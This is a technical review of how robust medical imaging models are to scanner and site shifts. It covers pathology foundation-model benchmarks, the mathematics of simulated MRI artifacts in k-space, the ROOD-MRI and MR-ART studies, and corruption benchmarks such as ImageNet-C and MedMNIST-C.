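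As in mammography, the classifiers' AUC mostly changed little across scanners, but their predicted probabilities did change. A fixed threshold could therefore give the same patient different results on different scanners. Kappa for agreement between decisions on the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and task.

CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most consistent models overall, but they were not among the most accurate. Consistency can also be misleading. The network pretrained on everyday photographs had the smallest feature differences between scanners because it produced similar features for all slides, even those from different patients. It was among the least accurate models on every task. Its predictions for HER2, a marker that was positive in only 8.8% of patients, were also fairly consistent, probably because it tended to classify every patient as negative.

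The PathoROB benchmark covers differences between whole hospitals. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, is high if the images that a model's features place close together tend to share a tissue or cancer type, and low if they tend to share a medical centre.

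An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), introduced the index and found that biology outweighed the medical centre in only one of the models it tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. Kömen and colleagues found that models with a low index also tended to generalize worse, so here the feature measure has some connection with errors.

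The index does not isolate the effect of the scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) notes that PathoROB's centres also differ in staining, surgical technique and laboratory protocols. This may explain why two studies disagree about scale. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.69 between PathoROB scores and the amount of training data, whereas Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship when only the scanner changed. More training data may make models more robust to differences in staining and tissue preparation, but not much more robust to differences between scanners.

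The choice of measure probably shouldn't decide which model a hospital buys. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another measure of features and reports that it ranks 20 models similarly across three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. A stable ranking is helpful, but it does not show that the top model makes the fewest diagnostic errors. Some of PathoROB's creators also have a commercial interest, since they work for Aignostics. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the company uses PathoROB to demonstrate the robustness of its own model, Atlas 2.

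Tests of accuracy can also give better results than tests of features. Thiringer and colleagues ranked Virchow and UNI2-h poorly on several feature measures. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, reports that Virchow and a version of UNI were among the models that performed well on new stains and scanners, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

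### Does removing device information help?

If a model relies on the device, one remedy is to remove that information. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the device or another unwanted detail, while the diagnostic model learns to make its predictions and cause the second network to fail. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used this method to stop a model from relying on whether the X-ray beam entered through the patient's front or back. The model then did better than a standard model on images from an outside hospital. In the M&Ms heart competition, however, teams that trained their models not to recognise the vendor did no better than teams that used thorough augmentation.

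Removing information about the hospital has an inherent limit when disease rates differ between sites. In the invented example, even perfect diagnoses would give clues to the hospital, because 94% of the positive results would come from the first one. To hide the hospital completely, a model would have to flag the same share of patients at both. If it flagged 160 of 1,000, it would miss at least 140 of the 300 cases at the first hospital and wrongly flag at least 140 healthy people at the second. A safer approach is to balance the disease rates in the training data, as in the middle row of Zech and colleagues' experiment, or to remove only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis.

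Rahbar measured how much performance can suffer when site information is removed by deleting the combinations of features that a site classifier uses. Deletion did little harm when the task was to predict one fact about a person. Accuracy for sex at new sites rose from 58.0% to 62.6%, which was not a significant gain. But when Rahbar deleted site information at all five stages of the network that outlines brain structures, its Dice score fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random combinations left it at 0.83.

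The features that identified the site therefore also contained anatomical information that the model needed. The result may exaggerate the harm from altering these features, because the decoder had learned from the original ones and had no chance to adapt. Rahbar also had no scans of the same person at two sites, so the method could not easily separate differences between scanners from differences between people.

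Results in pathology are better. Ryu and colleagues altered the colours and style of their training images and rewarded the model for giving the same outline before and after. With their best version, agreement between the worst pair of scanners rose from 0.76 to 0.85, and accuracy against the experts' outlines rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. When they gave consistency too much weight, agreement continued to improve but accuracy fell, which is possible because a model that always draws the same outline is perfectly consistent even if the outline is useless.

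*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) took a similar approach with 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. It trained thousands of models on features from eight foundation models and found that penalising sensitivity to technical differences also improved accuracy. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* fine-tuned ten foundation models directly, which raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks.

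*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also raised the index for every model it tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. But on one of PathoROB's datasets, the features separated the tissue classes slightly less well after fine-tuning. The loss was small compared with the gain in robustness, but the fine-tuning may remove some useful information along with the unwanted kind.

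The better results may come partly from paired scans of the same slide, which let a model learn to ignore the scanner without ignoring the disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* used 54 specimens scanned this way to train its correction and kept 224 others for testing. Brain and heart researchers rarely have scans of the same patient from different machines. In pathology, Kömen and colleagues reduced errors by standardising the stain colours and adjusting the features for each centre, but could not eliminate them.

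Another option is to use the device information to choose a model. Konz and Mazurowski had their network identify the manufacturer of each breast scan, then applied either the GE or the Siemens tumour model. Accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 68.8% for the GE model alone and 56.5% for the Siemens model alone. Using the manufacturer's true name gave 77.4%, so the network's few mistakes barely reduced accuracy. A hospital can usually read the name from the image file, so the network is most useful when that record is missing. The researchers did not compare this approach with a single model trained on both makes, and a scan from a third manufacturer would still go to a model that had not trained on that manufacturer's scans.

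## Simulating MRI motion, bias fields and undersampling

A developer who has no scans from a new MRI scanner can still simulate some of the faults it might produce. Many of these faults arise in the raw measurements, called k-space, so a realistic simulation has to alter those measurements rather than the finished image.

### From k-space to an image

Adding up enough waves can reproduce any row of pixels. Each wave has a frequency (how often it rises and falls across the row), a height, and a phase (the position of its peaks). The Fourier transform finds the waves that make up a row, and the inverse Fourier transform adds them up to recover the row. In a whole image, the waves are patterns of stripes with different widths and directions.

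An MRI scanner varies the magnetic field across the body so that each measurement captures one wave, or stripe pattern, across the whole image rather than one pixel. The measurements fill a grid called k-space, usually one line at a time, and a computer turns the full grid into an image. The centre of k-space holds the broad stripes, which determine overall brightness and contrast, and the outer lines hold the fine stripes, which make edges sharp.

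For a row of N pixels with brightness f(y), measurement number k is

F(k) = Σ f(y) e^(−2πiky/N)

The last term is an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on k and y. The sum, F(k), is also an arrow, and its length and angle give the height and phase of the wave. Every measurement depends on every pixel and vice versa, so a fault in a few lines can affect the whole image.

### Movement during the scan

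If the head shifts by d pixels, f(y) becomes f(y − d), and each measurement becomes

F_moved(k) = e^(−2πikd/N) F(k)

The arrows keep their lengths but turn by an angle proportional to k, a pattern called a phase ramp. In a 256-line scan, a shift of two pixels turns line 1 by about 3°, line 32 by 90° and line 64 by 180°, so the wave from line 64 darkens the places it should brighten.

If the head were in the new position for the whole scan, the ramp would just move the image by two pixels. The artifact appears because the scanner records some lines before the movement and the rest after it, so the waves no longer line up. Rotating the head rotates its k-space by the same angle. After a rotation, the scanner therefore measures the wrong stripes, which leaves gaps in some parts of k-space and overlaps in others.

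The timing of a movement affects how the artifact looks. *A k-Space Model of Movement Artefacts* (Shaw, Sudre and colleagues, 2020) reports that movement while the scanner is recording near the centre of k-space tends to cause ghosts, which are faint copies of the head. Movement while it is recording near the edges often causes ringing, or ripples beside sharp boundaries. Small movements throughout the scan cause slight blurring, which is the most common result.

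### Why skipping lines folds the image

Scanners often skip lines of k-space to save time, which is called undersampling. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 6, 2, 0 and 0 has the k-space measurements 8, 6 − 2i, 4 and 6 + 2i. If a program replaces the second and fourth measurements with zeros and applies the inverse transform, the row becomes 3, 1, 3, 1. This is the original row at half brightness (3, 1, 0, 0) plus a copy of it shifted by two pixels (0, 0, 3, 1).

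The same thing happens in a scan with 256 lines. Keeping every second line and filling the rest with zeros multiplies line k by ½(1 + (−1)^k), which is 1 for even lines and 0 for odd ones. The first part of this expression gives the image at half strength. The second part, (−1)^k, turns each line by 180° more than the one before it, which is exactly the phase ramp for a shift of 128 pixels. The result is

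½ f(y) + ½ f(y − 128)

Anything that moves off one side of the image reappears on the other, so the head folds onto itself.

Ordinary blur can't reproduce the displaced copies that undersampling creates. For example, undersampling can turn a single bright point with a value of 100 at pixel 60 into two points with a value of 50, at pixels 60 and 188. A simple blur would spread the same point over pixels 59, 60 and 61, with values of 25, 50 and 25. Because blur mixes only nearby pixels, it never puts a copy of the skull in the middle of the brain. In k-space, blur weakens the outer lines and leaves the phases unchanged, whereas motion changes the phases and undersampling removes lines throughout the grid.

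Regular movement, such as breathing, produces ghosts in a similar way. Suppose the scanner records the even lines with the body in one position, f, and the odd lines with it in another, g. The image is then

½ [f(y) + g(y)] + ½ [f(y − 128) − g(y − 128)]

The first part is the average of the two positions and looks slightly blurred. The second part is a ghost made from their difference, so it mostly contains edges. If the body doesn't move, f and g are equal and the ghost disappears.

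### Bias fields and noise

A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across an MRI scan, caused for example by tissue near a receiving coil giving a stronger signal. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, a set of tools for testing how well networks cope with MRI faults, model it as

S(x) = e^(B(x)) I(x)

where I is the original image and B is a third-order polynomial with random coefficients. The exponential keeps the multiplier positive. In a simple case, B rises steadily from −0.5 on the left of the image to 0.5 on the right. Brightness is then multiplied by 0.61 on the left and 1.65 on the right, so the same tissue looks 2.7 times as bright on one side as on the other.

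Random noise also behaves differently in MRI than in a photograph. Each arrow has two components, both with their own noise, but the usual MRI image shows only the arrow's length:

S = √((I + N₁)² + N₂²)

The brightness of each pixel is the length of a two-component signal, which can't be negative, so noise brightens the dark areas. This is called Rician noise. If the noise in each component has a standard deviation of σ, empty air has an average brightness of 1.25σ instead of 0, while tissue with a true brightness of 3σ has an average of 3.17σ. The contrast between them falls from 3σ to 1.92σ. Adding bell-curve noise to the finished image would leave the average contrast at 3σ.

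*A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (2021) gets the right pattern by adding Gaussian noise to k-space and then computing the image. *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality* (2020) removes lines from k-space to imitate wrap-around, in which the part of the body outside the field of view appears on the opposite side of the image. It also cuts off the outer part of k-space along one axis to imitate low resolution.

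### The simulation step by step

Many researchers use TorchIO, a free software library that Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin (2021) built for loading and altering medical images. Its motion tool follows a method that Shaw's team introduced in *MRI k-Space Motion Artefact Augmentation* (2019). The team's longer paper gives the steps:

1. Draw a random series of head movements, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 10 mm along each axis. Small movements are more common than large ones, and all times during the scan are equally likely.
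2. Subtract the average movement, giving more weight to positions that contribute more signal to the image.
3. Apply each movement to the original image, which gives one copy of the head for each position.
4. Compute the k-space of each copy.
5. Take from each copy only the part that the scanner would have recorded while the head was in that position, and combine these parts into one grid.
6. Apply the inverse Fourier transform and keep the lengths of the arrows.

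The fifth step is K = Σ MᵢKᵢ, where Kᵢ is the k-space for position i and Mᵢ is 1 for the measurements made at that position and 0 for the rest. The second step matters because testers reuse the expert's outline of the original image. Without that step, the simulated head could end up several millimetres from the outline, and a model that had found the brain correctly would score lower.

TorchIO's *Augmentation* page lists the settings for each artifact:

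| Artifact | Main settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Rotation, shift, number of movements | Up to 10°, up to 10 mm, 2 movements |
| Ghosting | Number of ghosts, strength, share of the centre to restore | 4 to 10 ghosts, strength 0.5 to 1, central slice only |
| Bias field | Largest coefficient, order of the polynomial | 0.5, third order |
| Noise | Standard deviation | 0 to 0.25 |
| Spike | Number of spikes, strength relative to the k-space maximum | 1 spike, strength 1 to 3 |

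A spike is a single false measurement in k-space, which covers the image with stripes. Ghosting weakens or deletes every nth plane of k-space but keeps the centre. With two ghosts at full strength, it is almost the same as the undersampling example. By the same mathematics, each ghost has roughly 1/n of the original brightness, so an image with fewer ghosts has a stronger artifact.

Some of these defaults can mislead. TorchIO's noise is Gaussian, so Boone and colleagues had to program Rician noise themselves. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is severe in an image with values from 0 to 1 but invisible in one with values in the hundreds. Boone and colleagues avoid this by setting the noise as a fraction of the image's spread in brightness. Tool names can also change. TorchIO's *Augmentation pipelines* tutorial uses "Noise" where the older page has "RandomNoise", so testers should report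 the software version along with the settings.

### Setting the strength from real scans

The defaults suit data augmentation, which benefits from a wide variety of images. A stress test should instead cover the faults a hospital is likely to see. Boone and colleagues chose their five severity levels by looking at many images and comparing them with faults they knew from multi-site studies. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured how much scans vary in practice.

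A hospital can do some of this measurement itself. The scan protocol lists the phase-encoding direction, along which ghosts appear, and the order in which the scanner records the lines. To estimate noise, staff can scan a motionless object twice, subtract one image from the other, and divide the standard deviation of the difference in a bright area by √2. For bias fields, they can run a standard correction program on local scans and fit a polynomial to the logarithm of each estimated field. The range of the coefficients across scans is the range to simulate.

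The tester also has to add the bias field at the right point in the processing. Boone and colleagues corrected their scans for uneven brightness, then added an artificial field and gave the images to the network. If a hospital's software corrects every new scan automatically, the tester should add the simulated field before that correction, or the test will exaggerate the problem.

Realistic settings for motion are harder to choose because an image doesn't show exactly how the head moved. A tester can simulate motion on clean scans and adjust its strength until standard measures of image quality change as much as they do between real still and moving scans. The moving scans should include those that staff rejected and repeated, because an archive of only accepted scans would understate the motion. Nárai, Hermann and colleagues (2022), in *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*, cite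 a study in which 19.8% of clinical MRI examinations included a sequence repeated because of motion.

### How much each artifact harms segmentation

Boone and colleagues trained networks to outline the hippocampus, the fluid-filled ventricles and white matter hyperintensities on brain MRI. The hippocampus is important for memory, and white matter hyperintensities are bright lesions often linked to ageing and disease of the small blood vessels. The researchers removed scans with visible artifacts, then applied 11 alterations at five severity levels to the test images.

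Their summary score is a weighted average of the loss in Dice score over the five levels. Each level has two thirds of the weight of the next milder one, because extreme faults are rarer. The mildest level counts for 38% of the score and the harshest for 8%. The table shows the losses for a U-Net trained with random flipping as the only augmentation. On clean images, its Dice scores were 0.86 for the hippocampus, 0.95 for the ventricles and 0.86 for the lesions.

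| Alteration | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smoothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Random motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Lower resolution in all directions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Noise did the most damage, but a stronger bias field or weaker noise would change the ranking, so the table doesn't show that noise is a greater danger than bias fields in hospitals. Comparing the tasks is more informative, because all three networks were tested at the same settings. Ghosting was about three times as harmful for lesions as for the other two structures. A ghost of the skull can look like a bright lesion beside the ventricles, and this happened most often when there were only two ghosts.

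Such false lesions can be harder to notice than missed ones. If a network detects almost no lesions, the tiny total lesion volume stands out, but a few extra lesions may leave that total within the normal range.

When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 16% to 32% of the image's own, the average Dice score fell by at least half in all three tasks. A trained reader could still outline the lesions at 80% noise, so the networks were failing on images that still contained the necessary information.

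The amount of the image that a network processed at once also affected how much its accuracy fell. In one example, barely visible motion lowered the Dice score for the ventricles from 0.96 to 0.88 for a network that processed blocks 96 mm wide, and from 0.93 to 0.46 for one that processed 32 mm blocks. With local detail disturbed, the smaller blocks contained too little of the surrounding anatomy for the network to locate the ventricles.

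Boone and colleagues also compared the U-Net with UNETR, which uses a transformer. This type of network can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer. In the next table, the fourth column is a weighted average that includes the clean images, and the last column shows how often the network outlined nothing.

| Task | Network | Dice, clean | Dice, clean and altered | Empty outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
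| Hippocampus | U-Net | 0.86 | 0.79 | 7.4% |
| Hippocampus | UNETR | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.3% |
| Ventricles | U-Net | 0.96 | 0.88 | 7.8% |
| Ventricles | UNETR | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.9% |
| Lesions | U-Net | 0.86 | 0.74 | 6.1% |
| Lesions | UNETR | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.7% |

The U-Net and UNETR performed almost equally on clean images, but the U-Net failed completely far more often on altered ones. The gap was largest for alterations that destroy fine detail. On strongly smoothed images, the U-Net's score for the ventricles fell to 0.04, while UNETR's stayed above 0.50. The comparison appears to use one training run per network, so part of the difference could come from the random seed.

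Adding the alterations to the training images reduced the average loss from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus and from 0.18 to 0.08 for lesions. Much of the remaining loss for lesions came from ghosting, where the loss fell only from 0.28 to 0.19. When the researchers trained with noise alone, the network tolerated noise only up to the strongest level used in training.

These gains may be smaller on real scans, because the same program altered both the training and the test images, and a network can learn the patterns a simulator makes. The same concern applies when other researchers reuse the tools. For example, *MID* (2026) applied ROOD-MRI's ghosting, noise and motion to prostate scans.

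### Simulated and real head movement

The MR-ART dataset lets researchers compare simulated motion with real motion. Nárai and colleagues scanned 148 healthy adults on one 3-tesla Siemens scanner. Each volunteer lay still for one scan, nodded five times during another and nodded ten times during a third, though one of the moving scans is missing for eight people. Two neuroradiologists split the images between them and rated each one as good, medium or unusable, without knowing which type of scan it came from.

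A tester could add simulated motion from five nods to a person's still scan, then compare a model's outline on that scan with its outline on the real five-nod scan. The outline from the still scan could serve as the reference for both, so the test would need no new expert labels. The dataset paper does not make this comparison.

The scanner settings allow a rough check of whether common simulations disturb a realistic share of k-space. The scanner skipped every second plane, so it needed to record roughly 128, at about one every 2.3 seconds. The instruction to move stayed on the screen for five seconds. If each nod lasted that long, five nods would disturb about 11 planes, or 9% of the total, and ten nods about 17%.

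*A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Model for MRI Brain Motion Correction* trains its model on simulated motion and uses MR-ART to test it on real motion. The simulation disturbs 5, 10 or 15 bands of three to seven lines each. In an image with 256 lines, these settings would disturb about 10%, 20% or 29% of the data if the bands did not overlap. The two lower settings are close to the estimates for five and ten nods. *Res-MoCoDiff* uses a similar design.

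TorchIO's default simulates two lasting head movements at random times, so the head spends on average two thirds of the scan away from its starting position. The MR-ART volunteers, however, returned their heads to the original position after each nod. To imitate them, a tester would need to program brief tilts in one direction, with the head back in place between them.

Shaw and colleagues provide more direct evidence about real motion. They collected 106 pairs of brain scans in which one scan had an artifact and a repeat scan of the same person did not. They trained networks to outline the cortex, the hippocampus and the space inside the skull, then measured how well each network's outlines agreed between the two scans in a pair. The networks trained with simulated motion in half of their images had the highest Dice agreement for all three structures.

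Simulated motion therefore helped the networks handle real motion. Ordinary augmentation with rotations, shifts and changes of size produced the largest improvement, and simulated motion added a smaller one. The test measured consistency, which a network can achieve by making the same mistake on both scans.

Results on the real pairs did not fully match those on simulated images. For the hippocampus, ordinary augmentation did better than motion augmentation on the simulated test set but worse on the real pairs. The simulation may not be at fault, because the two tests used different references. Still, a developer who relied only on the simulated results might have chosen the wrong training method.

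In a second experiment, Shaw and colleagues trained a network to remove artifacts, using only simulated examples. The gap between results on simulated and real images was larger this time. The network reduced the median error by 21% on new simulated images, from 0.00434 to 0.00343, but by less than 2% on real ones, from 0.00302 to 0.00297, which was not statistically significant. It mostly blurred the real images and could not restore lost detail.

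The figures probably exaggerate the difference. The real scans started with a smaller error, so there was less to correct, and some of that error came from imperfect alignment between the two scans, which the network couldn't fix. Even so, the remaining visible artifacts show that the network had not learned to undo many kinds of real motion. Simulated examples that make a segmentation network more robust may still not be realistic enough to train a network to correct motion, which is a harder task.

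MR-ART is limited because its volunteers were all healthy, used the same scanner and nodded on command. A confused patient may turn, cough or slowly slide down the table. Researchers have also begun to test models trained entirely on simulated artifacts on MR-ART. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* does this and adds data from other scanners and populations, which is sensible because success on MR-ART alone might not carry over to a different protocol.

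### What a finished image has lost

Most simulations start from a finished image because hospitals rarely keep k-space data. *Swin Transformer and the Unet Architecture to Correct Motion Artifacts* notes that matching k-space data with and without motion are especially hard to obtain. A program can always compute k-space data from a finished image, but they differ from the data the scanner measured.

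A finished image contains brightness but not phase, which makes its k-space symmetrical. In the four-pixel example, the second and fourth measurements were 6 − 2i and 6 + 2i, so a program could calculate either one exactly from the other. In a real scan, slight variations in the magnetic field give different tissues different phases and break this symmetry. A method that seems to recover missing data perfectly from a finished image may therefore do much worse on real measurements.

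A finished image also lacks the separate signals from the receiving coils, which scanners use to undo the folding caused by skipped lines. Suppose two pixels with brightness 80 and 40 fold onto each other. Coil A receives the first at full strength and the second at 20%, while coil B does the reverse. Coil A measures ½(80 + 8) = 44 and coil B measures ½(16 + 40) = 28. Only 80 and 40 satisfy both equations. Undersampling a finished image gives only ½(80 + 40) = 60, which fits any two values that add up to 120.

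Reconstruction has usually removed most of the folding from a real accelerated scan, leaving uneven noise and faint traces of folding. Filling skipped k-space lines with zeros therefore simulates a scan that few hospitals would use. Simulating motion from a finished image is also unrealistic, because the bright and dark areas that the coils produced move with the head, while in a real scan the coils stay in place.

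Earlier processing can cause another error. Some scanners measure 128 lines and add zeros around them to make a smoother 256-line image. A researcher who converts this image back to k-space and keeps the central 128 lines appears to have halved the data, but has removed only the added zeros. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues warned in *Implicit Data Crimes* (2022) that tests on processed data like this can make reconstruction methods look better than they are.

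Losing the phase and coil data matters less for segmentation, because the network reads finished images and the simulated artifact only has to look right in them. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is approximate, since real artifacts also depend on the coils, the pulse timing and the order of the measurements. They argue that a more detailed simulator would take longer to run and still be approximate. Their improvement on real scans supports using the simple version for training. A simulation used for testing has to meet a higher standard, because a hospital may rely on the result to decide whether a model is safe.

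Very strong motion is a further problem for any simulation. If a patient holds one position for half of the scan and another for the rest, there is no single correct outline, so a low Dice score is weak evidence that the model is poor. The hospital would probably repeat such a scan anyway.

### Changing the real protocol

Another option is to change the scanner's settings and keep the object the same. *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), a study from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), scanned 16 pieces of fruit of four types with five MRI sequences. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the fruit from radiomic features, which are numbers that describe a region's shape, brightness and texture.

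The researchers compared classifiers that used all 107 features, only those that were reliable on a particular sequence, or only eight that stayed stable across sequences. All three did about equally well on the training sequence. On other sequences, which were a real change of protocol, the classifiers with the eight stable features kept much more of their accuracy.

Calibration suffered more than accuracy. When the sequence and the outline of the fruit both changed, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies reached 0.4. A classifier that was 90% confident might then be right only half the time. Training on several sequences reduced the losses but did not remove them. With only 16 objects, the study can't show how large these effects would be in patients, and the paper describes its findings as a source of hypotheses. The study's advantage is that a real scanner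 produced the image changes, so they include the effects that a simulation from finished images leaves out.

*Any-to-All MRI Synthesis* (Pu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniSyn, a model that generates missing types of MRI scan for patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the area behind the nose. The researchers tested it on images with graded amounts of simulated motion and noise, and compared it with seven other models on one internal dataset and two from outside hospitals.

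Averaged over six conversions between scan types, OmniSyn's structural similarity to the real scans was 0.907 on the internal data and 0.890 and 0.884 on the two external sets, the highest of the models compared on all three. ResViT and a diffusion model scored almost the same on the internal data, at 0.883 and 0.884, but on the second external set ResViT scored 0.859 and the diffusion model 0.835. The images in that set were noisier and varied more in brightness, so testing both models on internal images with simulated noise might have revealed the difference before either was used at another hospital.

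## Corruption benchmarks for medical images

When researchers simulate image faults with their own settings, their results are hard to compare, because teams may disagree on what counts as strong noise. A corruption benchmark fixes the alterations and their strengths, so every model is tested on the same altered images. Most medical corruption benchmarks follow the design of ImageNet-C, the set of altered everyday photographs on which identically trained networks performed differently.

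### The ImageNet-C recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set. A researcher trains a model on ordinary images and then measures its error rate on each copy.

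Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a reference model, an older network called AlexNet. For model f and corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s)

where E is the error rate and both sums run over the severity levels, s = 1 to 5. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet always scores 100%, and lower is better.

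A model that makes few errors on clean images has a head start on this measure. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's clean error:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The table gives error rates for two invented models and a reference model on two corruptions, averaged over the five levels.

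| Model | Clean | Noise | Blur | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 70% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 69% | 142% |
| B | 30% | 55% | 45% | 77% | 79% |

Model A's mCE is the average of 50/70 and 40/60, or 69%. Its relative mCE is the average of (50 − 10)/(70 − 40) and (40 − 10)/(60 − 40), or 142%. Model A therefore does better than model B on mCE but worse on relative mCE. A hospital would normally choose A, because it makes fewer errors than B on clean, noisy and blurred images. The relative score is more useful as a warning that A's result on clean images greatly overstates how well it will do on poor ones.

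A model can make fewer errors than another on corrupted images while losing more of its clean performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50 but a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs but lost slightly more of its clean performance. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, compared four small networks on seven sets of medical images. ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance under corruption, more than any other network, but its average rank on the corrupted images was 3.14 out of four. The researchers' own network, ZACH-ViT, kept 92% and had an average rank of 1.57. ABMIL had less performance to lose because its clean score was lower on most of the datasets.

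### MedMNIST-C

Corruption benchmarks for ordinary photographs include snow and fog, which do not occur in medical images. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) adapted the method to 12 public datasets covering nine types of medical image, and chose corruptions to suit each type. JPEG compression and pixelation apply to all 12 datasets. Microscope slides also get air bubbles and stain deposits, dermoscopic images get black corners and overlaid characters, and ultrasound gets speckle noise. The nine types do not include MRI, whose faults are harder to imitate in a finished image.

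Many of the datasets contain far more images of one class than another, so the benchmark uses balanced error, which is 1 minus the average accuracy across the classes. If a test set has 90 healthy patients and 10 diseased ones, a model that calls everyone healthy has an ordinary error of 10% but a balanced error of 50%, because its accuracy is 100% on healthy patients and 0% on diseased ones. Di Salvo and colleagues use balanced error in both ImageNet-C formulas, again with AlexNet as the reference, to calculate BE and its relative version, rBE.

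The next table shows their results for five networks, averaged over the 12 datasets and three random seeds. The last five columns give BE for each group of corruptions.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | BE | rBE | Digital | Noise | Blur | Colour | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
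| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 | 166.1 | 177 | 110 | 123 | 148 | 95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 | 148.4 | 145 | 124 | 100 | 124 | 78 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 | 114.0 | 128 | 87 | 91 | 84 | 80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 | 59.9 | 74 | 50 | 77 | 80 | 71 |

DenseNet-121 scored 0.9 points higher than ViT-B/16, a transformer, on clean images but 12.6 points lower on corrupted ones. Each figure is an average over three seeds, so the table does not show whether retrained copies of the same network also differed from each other.

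ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both did worse than AlexNet on corrupted images, although both did better than AlexNet on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets may explain the difference. The BE columns can't show which kind of corruption causes the most errors, because they measure errors relative to AlexNet's. ResNet-50's score of 177 for digital corruptions means that it made 77% more errors on them than AlexNet did, and the score may be high because AlexNet made unusually few.

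The relative measure, rBE, needs even more care. VGG16 lost 14.6 points of balanced accuracy and AlexNet lost 15.8, yet VGG16's rBE of 114.0 implies that it lost more than AlexNet. This is probably because rBE averages ratios. If AlexNet loses one point on some corruption and another model loses three, the ratio is 300%, and a few such ratios can outweigh many ordinary ones. The plain loss in accuracy doesn't support Di Salvo and colleagues' description of VGG16's drop as severe.

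Researchers sometimes cite weaker evidence that a model can have higher clean accuracy and still be less robust. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images that MedMNIST-C also uses. They measured how often each model still gave the right label when they altered an image at random within set limits. ResNet-50 had the higher clean accuracy but did slightly worse when the colour saturation changed, at 76.89% compared with 77.03% for ResNet-18.

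With 7,180 test images, a gap of 0.14 points could easily be due to chance. ResNet-50 was well ahead on out-of-focus images (72.32% vs. 66.03%) and barely ahead on motion blur (40.74% vs. 40.20%). The study supports the modest conclusion that a better clean score may bring no improvement on a particular corruption. The gap between DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 is much stronger evidence.

### Training on the test's own corruptions

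A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by adding the benchmark's corruptions to the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this because it would make the model look more robust than it is. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. They also supply four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens, so developers can adjust their models without using the 15 test corruptions.

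Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tested it on the corrupted images. Without augmentation, its average AUC was 84.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on the same corruptions used in the test raised the average by 9.2 points.

They then repeated the experiment with the corruptions sorted into five groups (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific). They trained the network on some groups and tested it on one left out of training, rotating the groups so that each served as the test. The gain fell to 4.0 points, so more than half of the original improvement depended on training on the test corruptions.

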